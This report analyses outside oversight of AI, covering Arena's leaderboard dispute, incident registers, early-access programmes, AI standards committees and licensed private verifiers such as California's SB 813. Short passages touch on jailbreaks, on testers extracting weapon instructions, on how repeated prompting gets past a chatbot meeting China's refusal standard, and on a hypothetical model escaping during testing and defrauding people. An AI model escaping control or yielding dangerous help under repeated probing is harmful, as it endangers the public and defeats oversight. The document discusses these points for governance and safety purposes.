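Access to voters' prompts may also help developers raise their models' scores. By the study's estimate, Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30 per cent. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a small model's fine-tuning from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate against a rival rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent on a test built from Arena prompts, but its score on a general-knowledge exam fell slightly. Arena replied that the test used 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result might not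 carry over to live voting.

Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said the study began when one of their models seemed to appear in too few contests. Arena denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could test privately and that Cohere had tested more unreleased models in 2025 than OpenAI or xAI had.

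The criticism had some effect. In May 2025, a month after the study appeared, LMArena (2025), as the site was then called, promised to publish a list of retired models and all the votes behind the leaderboard. The researchers had found that 205 models had quietly dropped out of the voting, although Arena listed only 47 as retired. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that any model tested before its release will carry a "preliminary" score until enough new votes arrive. But developers may still test several versions privately, and only they see the results, although the researchers had asked Arena to limit the number of versions and publish every score.

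Arena's voters judge the models but do not make the rules, so it is much less of a community than Debian. It became a company in April 2025. Roof and Drew's *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* lists OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among its customers, and Arena ranks models from all four. Voters could not have spotted the private testing from their own contests, because the models were anonymous. Researchers who had a large collection of data and a commercial reason to look discovered it.

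### Registers of harm

The AI Incident Database records harms and near misses involving AI systems in use. Its founder, Sean McGregor, took the idea from the aviation industry, which credits incident reporting with much of its safety improvement. Anyone can submit an incident, and editors review each submission before publishing it. Submission is voluntary and brings no reward, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). In May 2024 the database held 657 incidents, while a similar register called AIAAIC held 905.

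Nobody knows what fraction of all incidents these are. The entries come mainly from news and trade media, as *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes, so harms that journalists don't cover are usually missing. The editors also have to decide what counts as an AI incident, which *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes as a foundational question. A rise in the count could therefore mean more harm, more press coverage or a broader definition. The database is useful for learning what kinds of things go wrong, but not for estimating how often they do.

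The comparison with aviation fails for finding causes, because air accident investigators can examine the flight recorder, while the database's editors have only what someone has published or volunteered. The developer holds the full records of what its system did. European law may narrow this gap for regulators. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains that the EU AI Act requires providers of AI with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents.

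There seems to be no documented case of a developer changing a system because of an entry in the database. The nearest evidence comes from Piao and colleagues, who linked 320 incidents to 47 AI companies and found that the companies tended to clarify their policies on AI flaws only after incidents occurred. The incidents may have prompted the changes, or both may have resulted from the spread of AI products.

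### Early access for chosen partners

A developer can give selected outsiders access to a model that it withholds from the public. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. The partners in this programme, Project Glasswing, included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, when the company invited about 150 more organisations. People now struggle to verify, report and repair the flaws as fast as the model finds them.

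Anthropic chose the partners by looking for organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. These criteria are sensible for protecting software but poor for choosing people to oversee Anthropic, which was not the programme's main purpose. The partners use Mythos to inspect their own code, so they learn about the model largely as a by-product. Anthropic lists safety testers among the groups it wants to add.

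Confidentiality agreements at first restricted what the partners could share. Tech Brew reported that Anthropic later relaxed them to let partners share findings with other companies, regulators and the public, and that Anthropic said the partners had originally asked for the restrictions. Cloudflare, which makes internet security software, published an account of its tests in May. But Anthropic still decides who gets its next model, which gives partners a reason to keep any criticism mild.

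The US government has also begun to influence who gets access to advanced models. An executive order in June 2026 created a voluntary government review of these models, lasting up to 30 days before release. In *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, O'Brien (2026) reports that Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, is concerned that the order gives the director of the National Security Agency too much discretion over which "trusted partners" get early access. The government later used export controls to suspend access to a newer model, Mythos 5, and then approved its return for some US organisations.

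### Where access runs out

Outside communities are better at checking than at the other three tasks of oversight, as long as the system is already public. Large numbers of users try things that a developer's own staff would not think of. Yet even a skilled outsider sees only the model's behaviour. Someone who reports a jailbreak can test whether the same prompt still works, but often can't tell whether the developer has fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked that wording. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's private versions but couldn't see their scores, so they had to run their own experiment.

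Communities can also write useful rules about their own work, such as a common form for reporting flaws. They are much less successful at settling disputes with a company. Arena itself ruled on the researchers' complaints against it, and they had nowhere to appeal. The only penalty most outsiders can impose is bad publicity. That worked quite well against Arena, whose leaderboard depends on public trust, but it would probably work less well against a developer whose customers care more about what a model can do.

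For dangers that someone must catch before release, publicity comes too late, and outsiders still need the developer's consent to test.

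## How do standards bodies make rules, and can they do it for AI?

A technical standard can specify a product, such as a USB plug. A management standard describes how an organisation should run itself, including who approves a product and what records to keep. Committees are writing both kinds for AI, and their rules on who can take part and what counts as agreement differ widely.

### One country, one vote

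The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee. Their members are national standards bodies from 165 countries, according to *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025), a Berkeley Technology Law Journal article that argues for governing AI mainly through private standards.

A new standard usually starts with a proposal from a national body. The committee's members vote on whether to start work on it, and several of them must promise to send experts. The experts write drafts, and the members comment on them until they broadly agree. All the national bodies then have 12 weeks to vote on the final draft.

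To pass, a draft needs the approval of two-thirds of the committee's active members who vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast can be against it. If 30 active members vote and no other country does, 20 votes in favour would meet the first condition, but the 10 against would be a third of the total, so the draft would fail. Abstentions don't count, and neither do votes against cast without a technical reason. If the experts then make technical changes, the draft goes to a second ballot of eight weeks. Members review each published standard at least every five years.

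Luxembourg's vote counts as much as the United States'. Companies and charities have no national vote and have to work through their national body, which sets its own rules on who may join. Mueller and Yoo favour private standards but think this system needs much improvement. Consumer and civil society groups can apply for "liaison" status, but its voting rights are so limited that they have to lobby the people who can vote.

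### Rough consensus

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's core protocols, has no formal members. Anyone can join its mailing lists and submit a draft. If a working group adopts the draft, participants argue about it, mostly by email, until the group's chairs judge that it has reached "rough consensus".

The chairs judge consensus by whether the group has dealt with each technical objection, not by counting votes. They may ask people at a meeting to hum for or against an idea, but only to find out where the disagreements lie. Pete Resnick, an IETF veteran, explained in a 2014 memo that five people in favour and a hundred against might still amount to rough consensus if the hundred only repeat a point that the group has already answered. One person who finds a real flaw can hold up a draft that everyone else likes.

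The wider IETF then has at least two weeks to comment, and a steering group reviews the draft. Any member of the group can hold the draft back until its authors resolve a problem. Someone who thinks a chair ignored an objection can appeal to the director responsible for that area of work, then to the whole steering group, and finally to a separate board. The committee that picks the IETF's leaders has ten voting volunteers, chosen at random from regular participants, and no more than two may share an employer. Python's council also allows no more than two members from the same employer.

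IETF engineers also want "running code", meaning working software that uses the proposed standard. A protocol reaches the highest grade only once it is widely used and at least two independently written programs have used it successfully with each other. In the 1980s ISO designed a rival set of network standards in advance, with the backing of many governments. According to Mueller and Yoo, ISO's standards were much more complex than was practical, and the IETF's protocols won.

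### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The best-known AI standard from ISO and the IEC is ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard published in December 2023. An organisation that follows it must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess and treat the risks of its AI systems, and assess their effects on individuals and society. It must also audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct what went wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, on matters such as data quality and suppliers, and the organisation has to justify leaving any of them out. A separate certification firm can audit the organisation against the standard and issue a certificate.

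Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Its managers identify unfair treatment of women as a risk and set a limit on how far women's average ranking may fall below men's. Staff test every new version against the limit. An auditor finds the policy, test records and signatures in order, and the company gets its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. But the software marks applicants down for career gaps, which more women than men have, and staff tested it only on people without gaps. The software therefore discriminates even though the company is following its process. A good auditor might question the choice of test data, but the standard sets no pass mark for the software itself.

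In February 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman that it had found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for meeting the EU AI Act's requirement for a quality management system, partly because the two texts define "risk" differently. ISO's management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about whether an organisation will achieve its objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. For example, a biased product may pose little risk to the company if nobody sues, but a large risk to the people it rejects.

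### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

American states adopt fire codes into law, but a voluntary standard can also carry legal weight without being adopted. Mueller and Yoo note that a court deciding whether an AI developer was negligent may treat compliance with a widely accepted standard as evidence, though not proof, of reasonable care. The U.S. Federal Trade Commission could also act against a firm that falsely claimed to follow a standard.

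The European Union relies on standards more systematically. Since 1985, many of its product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to "harmonised standards", which recognised private bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has approved a standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a firm following it meets the requirements it covers. This presumption moves the burden of proof to the authorities, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A firm may comply in some other way, but it must then show that its approach meets the requirements.

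Smith points out in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that the private bodies could in theory adopt standards that were "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong". Their standards have no legal effect, however, unless the Commission cites them.

### The European AI standards in late 2026

The Commission asked two of these private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for AI standards in May 2023, before the AI Act had passed, and revised the request in 2025. The request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. A joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards. Its experts join through their national standards bodies. They come from more than 20 countries, according to a presentation in the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). A finished draft normally goes to a public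 enquiry, where anyone can comment, and then to a formal vote by the national bodies.

Seven Commission officials were registered as observers on JTC 21 in February 2026. They attend meetings and explain the law, but they don't vote or write the text. A year earlier, about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. The Commission can refuse to cite a finished standard it finds inadequate and write its own "common specifications" instead. After citation, the European Parliament or a member state can still file a formal objection.

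By early December 2026 the Commission had cited one standard from this programme, EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July and the Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Several other draft standards went out for public enquiry in May, including the one in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The planned dates below come from iTeh Standards' catalogue entries *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*.

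| Standard | Subject | Progress in 2026 | Planned publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in October | Already published |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Public enquiry from May | Not given |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Public enquiry from May | January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging (automatic record-keeping) | Public enquiry from May | May 2027 |

EN 18286 fits the AI Act better than ISO/IEC 42001 does, but both are standards for managing an organisation. A firm that follows EN 18286 is presumed to have adequate quality management, though it must still show in other ways that its AI system is accurate and secure.

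The rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, were due to apply from August 2026. In July the EU postponed them, and its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) names the late standards as one of the reasons. JTC 21 cannot change the law, but its missed deadlines contributed to the delay. The Act will now take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

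None of these standards is aimed specifically at frontier models. The AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, and the Commission has endorsed a voluntary code of practice to help developers meet them. Following the code does not give developers the presumption of conformity.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. If a standard sets a minimum accuracy for software that ranks job applicants, the committee that wrote it has decided how many people the software may misjudge. Critics object that this lets engineers make a political choice.

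Mueller and Yoo accept that standards bodies cannot avoid value judgements. A benchmark for bias, for example, contains a judgement about how much discrimination to tolerate. But they argue that a well-designed committee can be a good place to debate values, as long as the people affected have a real say. The Commission argues that public bodies keep control of the outcome because officials check each standard before citing it.

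That check is useful, but it has a gap. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it cannot interfere with a standard's technical content once the standard satisfies the law. If the law only says "appropriate", a lax limit and a strict one might both satisfy it. Legislators could close much of this gap by asking the committee how to measure errors and then setting the limit themselves. Engineers know best how to detect a difference between men's and women's rankings, but they have no special authority to decide how large a difference society should accept.

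### Who sits on the committees?

In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting. The Commission replied with the results of a questionnaire that JTC 21's own inclusiveness group had launched in March 2025. According to the Commission, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

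That figure is weak evidence because it doesn't show how many of the independents were consultants with corporate clients, and the Commission did not give the response rate. The full results are on a platform that requires a login. The Commission has no official statistics of its own, and the committee's membership list shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. Outsiders therefore can't check either side's claim.

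Even an accurate count of experts would not show how much time each can spend on standards work. Mueller and Yoo note that large companies often employ people who work only on standards. These specialists can answer every proposal and submit many of their own, while a charity may have one person covering several committees.

Formal consensus does not necessarily protect a minority. Mueller and Yoo imagine a body in which civil society groups make up 15 per cent of the participants and most of them object to a proposal. The body could still declare consensus if nearly everyone else agreed and it had made a genuine effort to answer the objections. They suggest requiring consensus within each class of participant. This would stop companies from outnumbering everyone else, but it would also let any class, including companies, block a standard.

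Defenders of private standards have some good replies to concerns about company influence. Companies know how the systems work and have to apply the rules. The Commission argues that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21 would exclude all AI providers and much of the expertise. Companies also disagree among themselves, since a chipmaker and a firm that builds apps on someone else's model want different things. Companies influence government rule-making too. Mueller and Yoo cite a finding that industry groups had 170 times as many informal contacts with the US Environmental Protection Agency as public-interest groups did. But the agency's officials made the decision after those contacts, whereas company employees on a standards committee help make the decision themselves.

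Mueller and Yoo are less convincing when they argue that companies won't move to a more lenient body. They expect the groups left behind to write a stricter standard, and the public to turn against firms that reject it. The groups would need enough money and expertise to write a rival standard, yet the article describes how hard it is for them to take part in setting existing ones. The public would also have to notice which standard a company uses.

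### People affected by AI

EU law recognises four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment, which have little weight in standard-setting. All four follow the work of JTC 21. The small-business organisation leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the consumer organisation, ANEC, has experts in every working group. The environmental organisation mostly monitors the work. Some other groups also take part, including Equinet, which represents Europe's public equality bodies.

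Public money makes much of this possible. Each year the EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million and the trade unions' organisation €366,000, but these sums cover standards of every kind, from toys to machinery. The Commission acknowledges that such groups still find it hard to contribute because the process is long and expensive.

Attempts to speed up the work could make this worse. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided that some AI standards could skip the formal vote if the public enquiry went well (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). Comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version, so a standard might be published with a serious weakness that a group had already found. CEN and CENELEC called the measure exceptional and temporary. It was also optional, and EN 18286 did go to a formal vote, which closed in June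 2026 (iTeh Standards, *Artificial intelligence*).

### Paying to read the rules

Many standards bodies fund their work partly by selling the standards. ISO/IEC 42001 cost 199 Swiss francs, or about $250, in July 2025. That is a small expense for a large company, but it deters a student or a job applicant who wants to know what a certificate means. Charging for a standard is harder to justify when it has legal effects, because people should be able to read the law without buying it.

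In March 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union largely accepted this objection. The Commission had refused a request from two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Court ruled in case C-588/21 P that these standards were part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing them. By the same reasoning, the public gained a right to see EN 18286 when the Commission cited it.

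The ruling doesn't cover ISO/IEC 42001, which has no such status under the AI Act. It also leaves open whether the public may see how a committee reached its decisions. In April 2026, the European Ombudsman wrote to the Commission that the Court had taken no position on minutes, agendas or lists of participants (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). The Commission argues that these documents are not part of EU law and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially.

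The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. She accepted in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) that the Commission reviews the standards meaningfully before approving them, but urged it to press the private bodies to be more open.

Standards bodies reply that drafting costs money and that sales help pay for it. The IETF, however, lets anyone read its standards for free and gets its money from the Internet Society, a non-profit, and from meeting fees and sponsors. Free AI standards would need similar backers, and if most of the money came from AI developers, their influence over the standards might grow.

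### What ICANN's bylaws offer outsiders

A standards body could give outsiders legal rights against its leaders. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a private non-profit in California, coordinates the internet's naming system, which includes endings such as .com. Since 2016, its bylaws have allowed five groups from its wider community to dismiss the entire board or reject ICANN's budget if four of the five agree. The groups can enforce these rights in court. They represent the regional registries that hand out internet addresses, the managers of country domains such as .uk, those with an interest in domains such as .com, ordinary users, and governments.

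A person or company harmed by an ICANN decision can ask an independent panel whether ICANN broke its own bylaws. In 2010 a panel ruled against ICANN for rejecting .xxx, a domain for pornography. The ruling was only advisory, but ICANN approved the domain the following year. Under the 2016 bylaws, the panel's decisions are binding.

Despite these rights, people often object that the companies that run and sell domain names have too much power, according to Mueller and Yoo. Those companies belong to one of the five groups, so the "outsiders" who can dismiss the board include part of the industry. Still, the threat of dismissal gives a board a reason to listen, and a consumer group with a good case can win before the panel even if it would lose every vote.

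An AI standards body could adopt similar rules, giving consumer groups and unions a share in the power to dismiss its board and letting an independent panel hear complaints. The Commission says that CEN and CENELEC decide their own internal organisation, so the change would probably have to come from their members or from new legislation. The panel could rule that a committee had ignored its procedures, but it would find it much harder to decide whether a safety standard was good enough.

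### Tests for safety

People who write internet standards have a great advantage over people who write safety standards for AI. If two programs written by strangers from the same document can exchange messages, the protocol works, at least for those messages. If they can't, the programmers find out quickly, and lobbying can't change the result.

Mueller and Yoo's argument for competition between standards relies on this kind of feedback. In one of their examples, Wi-Fi beat Bluetooth as the way to connect devices to a local network because it was faster and had a longer range, which users could notice. But a hospital choosing between two diagnostic systems built to different safety standards can't easily see which will make fewer rare and serious mistakes, because both might run for years without an obvious failure.

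The same article argues that governments will struggle to regulate AI by setting performance targets, because its risks have no simple measure. The point is reasonable, but it also counts against private standards. If nobody can measure how safe two systems are, buyers can't favour the one built to the better safety standard, and companies have a reason to choose the cheaper standard. Mueller and Yoo warn that standardising too early can create an illusion of safety. But waiting for better tests exposes the public to the risks in the meantime.

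Some AI standards have tests nearly as clear as the IETF's. An inspector can trigger an event and check whether a system logged it. Researchers can compare software's readings of X-rays with diagnoses that doctors have confirmed. Judging whether a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon is much harder. If testers fail to get dangerous help from it, the model may be safe, or they may not have found the right prompt. The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards includes reproducible tests that show compliance objectively, but no committee yet has such a test for dangers like this one.

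## How would government-licensed private verifiers work?

A government could license several private organisations to verify AI systems, let each devise its own tests, and judge the organisations by the results. Standards committees, by contrast, try to agree on one set of requirements for everyone. Licensing verifiers is mostly untried for AI, but California passed a law in September 2026 that adopts part of the idea.

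### The regulatory market

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield introduced the general idea in a 2017 book about regulating the global economy. In December 2019 she and Jack Clark applied it to AI in a preprint, a few months after OpenAI released its early language model GPT-2. Clark went on to co-found Anthropic, which such a system would regulate. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, give the most developed version, including a plan for testing frontier models. It has four steps:

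1. Government decides what result it wants. This can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as no unjustified discrimination in hiring.
2. Government licenses several private regulators that can show that their methods achieve this result.
3. Companies that build or use AI must hire one of these regulators. They can choose which one, and switch later.
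4. Government audits the results that each regulator's clients achieve. It can restrict, suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients do badly.

The private regulator writes the detailed requirements and checks that its clients follow them. It could also fine them if the government authorised it to. A regulator of self-driving cars, for example, might collect data from its clients' vehicles and use machine learning to spot driving that makes accidents more likely.

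Private regulators would compete on price and efficiency but are not supposed to compete on safety, because each has to meet the government's target to keep its licence.

The main reason for using a market is to attract money and talent. Hadfield and Clark think that good tools for checking AI will need the same kinds of investors and engineers as AI itself, and that governments are badly placed to take the financial risks. Supervision might also become easier, because a government would oversee perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and each regulator would have a reason to expose a rival that cheated.

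A private regulator could work in many countries at once without their governments having to agree on a common rule. In one of the article's examples, Canada, Japan and the United Arab Emirates each set their own targets for fairness in facial recognition. Seven regulators check fairness in three ways: some audit the training data, some test the software in use, and one asks panels of people to judge individual cases. Each country licenses the regulators it trusts, and a company picks one that is licensed in the countries where it wants to sell.

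Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition between regulators fails when there are too few companies to regulate, and frontier AI is close to that point. If six developers were split equally among three regulators, each regulator would have two clients, and losing one could cost it half its income. A global market would help less with frontier AI than with facial recognition, because mostly the same few frontier developers sell everywhere.

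The system also needs a government willing to supervise it. Hadfield and Clark cite two cases where supervision failed. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies had legal protection from liability for their mistakes, and no government body formally supervised them. Before the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, government inspectors had repeatedly reported problems with how the Federal Aviation Administration oversaw Boeing, which certified much of its own work. They conclude that government must fund its supervision properly and hire its own technical experts.

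That conclusion is sensible, but it weakens one of the attractions of licensing, that government needs less expertise. CAISI, an obvious candidate to supervise verifiers in the United States, would first need much more money and expertise.

### One model, from application to release

Suppose a developer wants to release a new model in a country with a regulatory market, and the government wants to stop such models from helping terrorists make biological weapons. Hadfield and Clark work out this case in the most detail.

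The government first announces a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company. It also appoints and pays a group of experts, and gives them a general principle for awarding licences. The principle is that a tester's methods should justify "high confidence" that a model won't make it easier for terrorists to produce certain toxins, even when skilled attackers try to get help from it. The experts decide what counts as high confidence.

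Four testing companies apply. The experts examine their methods, license three and refuse the fourth. The developer must hire one of the three, and it chooses by comparing them on price and speed.

The developer pays the fee and gives the testers access to the model. The testers find a prompt that gets dangerous instructions out of it, and refuse to approve the model until the developer fixes the problem. The developer can fix it, abandon the release, or try another tester. Shopping around threatens the testers' independence. The main protection is that a tester that passes a dangerous model could lose its licence.

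After the release, the experts review the tester's work. If it is poor, they can revoke the tester's licence, and all of its clients have to find another tester. No official has to approve the model itself at any point.

### Ball's voluntary version

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) borrows heavily from the regulatory market but lets developers decide whether to join. A government commission would license private bodies to publish safety and security standards. These bodies would certify developers that met their standards and audit them every year. In return, certified developers would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits over injury or damage) when someone else misused their models.

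If a criminal used a certified developer's model to shut down a hospital's computers, for example, the hospital could sue the criminal but not the developer. The developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection also wouldn't apply if a model escaped during the developer's own testing and defrauded people, because no customer had misused it.

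Ball compares AI with electricity and the telephone network, whose providers generally aren't liable for crimes their customers commit. He also thinks lawsuits are a bad way to make safety rules, because judges and juries with no particular expertise would write them based on whichever cases happened to reach court.

The comparison with telephones is fair for many ordinary crimes, since a developer often can't tell a fraudulent email from an honest one. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, while a phone company can't block dangerous conversations. The threat of a lawsuit gives the developer a reason to do this training well.

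The protection could also leave some victims without compensation, such as a hospital that can't find its attacker. To soften this, Ball suggests that legislators could limit the protection to incidents that cause less than, say, $500 million of property damage. They could also replace it with a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which the victim could try to disprove.

Developers might all choose the most lenient body, and the other bodies might then relax their standards to win them back. To prevent this, Ball proposes that if the commission revoked a body's licence for negligence, every developer it had certified would lose its protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. Careful developers would therefore want to avoid a body with a reputation for being lax. The commission would also audit and re-license the bodies periodically. Legislators could require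 the bodies' staff to sell their shares in AI companies, or limit how many staff came from the industry.

The collective penalty could backfire, however. The commission could easily revoke the licence of a lax body used by one small developer, but if all the largest developers used that body, revocation would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, and the commission might hesitate. Developers might then be safer sharing one lax body than using separate ones. Ball calls the penalty blunt and intends it only for serious misconduct, which makes hesitation more likely. Hadfield and Clark suggest limiting each regulator's share of the market, which would also reduce this risk.

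Ball wants several competing bodies partly because he expects AI to change how people govern. If he is right, nobody yet knows what the best overseer would look like. One body might use AI to write model tests automatically, while another might have AI agents monitor developers. Some might specialise in open-weight models or in startups that build agents. Competition would help society discover which methods work.

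AI can do a lot of testing, as Claude Mythos Preview has shown with software flaws. But the best tools for testing frontier models may be other frontier models, which belong to the companies under review. Competition between verifiers also can't reveal the best method unless someone can tell which developers have become safer. Ball suggests that legislators could eventually compare verifiers by the number of harmful incidents involving their clients' models. This would work much better for common harms such as fraud than for rare catastrophes.

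### California's law

California's SB 813 was close to Ball's proposal when it began in 2025. According to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Attorney General would have given private bodies three-year licenses to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the person suing proved otherwise.

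The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 was much weaker and did not include that protection. An audit that followed a recognised standard is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome of a lawsuit over harm from AI (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Developers gain little from this, since courts could already count compliance with a standard in their favour.

Under the law, California's Government Operations Agency designates independent verification organizations (IVOs). By 1 January 2028, the agency must decide what applicants have to show and how to suspend or remove IVOs that perform badly. It must also set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The White House's deadline for frontier developers to hire outside auditors is a year earlier, so the first of those auditors will probably start work without a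 California designation.

The agency judges whether each applicant organisation has the expertise to assess AI risks using its own proposed benchmarks and methods. It does not set a maximum level of risk for models. An earlier version of the law, described in a California State Assembly analysis, would also have covered audits against an "advanced safety standard", but the final law omits this.

SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire an IVO, and it doesn't stop them from releasing a model after a bad assessment. An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The IVO also can't depend on the company for its management or operations. Each year it must report on its methods and on any changes to its funding that affect its independence, though it can redact trade secrets and security information.

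A companion law, AB 1405, covers AI auditors more generally. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state AI law must first register with the same agency. To register, auditors must describe their procedures and pay a fee, but they don't have to pass a competence test (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

Registered auditors can't audit systems they helped build. They also can't assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, had significant responsibility for its subject as an employee of the audited company. Licensed accountants may follow their own profession's rules instead.

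An early draft of AB 1405 would have banned auditors from taking a job with a company they had audited for 12 months after the audit. The final law bans them from taking such a job only while the audit is under way. Unless the agency adds a stricter rule, a company could hire its auditor as soon as the audit ends with a favourable report.

AB 1405 requires the auditor's report to list anything the auditor could not examine, including gaps in the access the company gave. This would help a reader distinguish a thorough audit from one in which the company withheld important records. But the auditor only has to give the report to the company, which might choose not to publish it. The report must also suggest fixes, where appropriate, for the problems the auditor found. Someone who later sued the company might use the report to show that the company knew about those problems, so some developers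 may decide against a voluntary audit.

The agency estimated that running a 2025 version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The final law allows the agency to recover its reasonable costs through fees. If 50 auditors split $5 million equally, each would pay $100,000 a year, which a large accounting firm could afford much more easily than a small group of AI researchers.

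The developer in the earlier example would have far more freedom under SB 813 than in a regulatory market:

| | Regulatory market | Ball's proposal | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the safety target? | Government | The private bodies, under licence | Nobody; each IVO proposes its own measures |
| Can the developer go without a verifier? | No | Yes, but without protection from misuse claims | Yes |
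| Who pays the verifier? | The developer | The developer | Usually the developer, at market rates |
| What if the verifier refuses approval? | The developer must fix the problem or find another verifier | The developer can release the model without legal protection | The developer can still release the model |
| Who can remove a bad verifier? | The licensing agency | The government commission | The Government Operations Agency |

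### Illinois and Congress

In July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a law that requires major frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). This creates demand for auditors, and California is trying to make sure that good ones exist, so the two states' laws could complement each other if Illinois accepts auditors that California has vetted.

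The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft by two members of the House of Representatives, would have licensed IVOs check whether developers follow the law and have reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. CAISI would analyse the IVOs' reports.

The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The definition includes only harm that the model causes in certain ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping human control. The draft covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had more than $50 million in revenue the previous year.

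Under this draft, a developer has reduced the risk enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh it, given the likelihood and size of each. This standard is extremely hard to apply. Suppose a model's expected benefits are $10 billion, but it might cause a catastrophe that kills 100,000 people. If a verifier values each life at $10 million, the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model passes if the probability of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, since the expected cost is $1 billion, but fails if it is 1 in 50, which raises the expected cost to $20 billion.

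Nobody can currently estimate such probabilities well enough to choose between those two figures, so two honest verifiers could easily reach opposite conclusions. The calculation also involves a political choice, because the people who benefit from the model may not be those who would die. Unless the government decides how to weigh the benefits against the deaths, a private company will, which is what Hadfield and Clark designed the regulatory market to prevent.

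The June text has no legal force, and any bill based on it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027. The text also includes a section on the "federalization" of state laws about developing AI models, which could displace some rules that states have just adopted. It is also unclear whether the US Constitution would let the government give private verifiers this much power.

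### Could a government license a weak test?

All of these schemes need tests that measure the right thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil liberties group, says in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that such tests are notoriously difficult to build. It adds that assessors struggle to predict how people will use or misuse an AI system and that there is little agreement about the key risks. A verifier could follow all of its procedures and still pass a dangerous model, and its government licence could give the public false confidence in that model.

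China's rules for chatbots illustrate the problem. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese technical standard that requires developers to have at least 500 test questions the model should refuse and 500 it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. An inspector can easily check these numbers, but they don't show how the model responds to questions outside the test. Repeated attempts can also get past a model that meets the standard. If it has a 5 per cent chance of answering a forbidden question each time, and the attempts are independent, someone who asks 20 times has about a 64 per cent chance of getting an answer.

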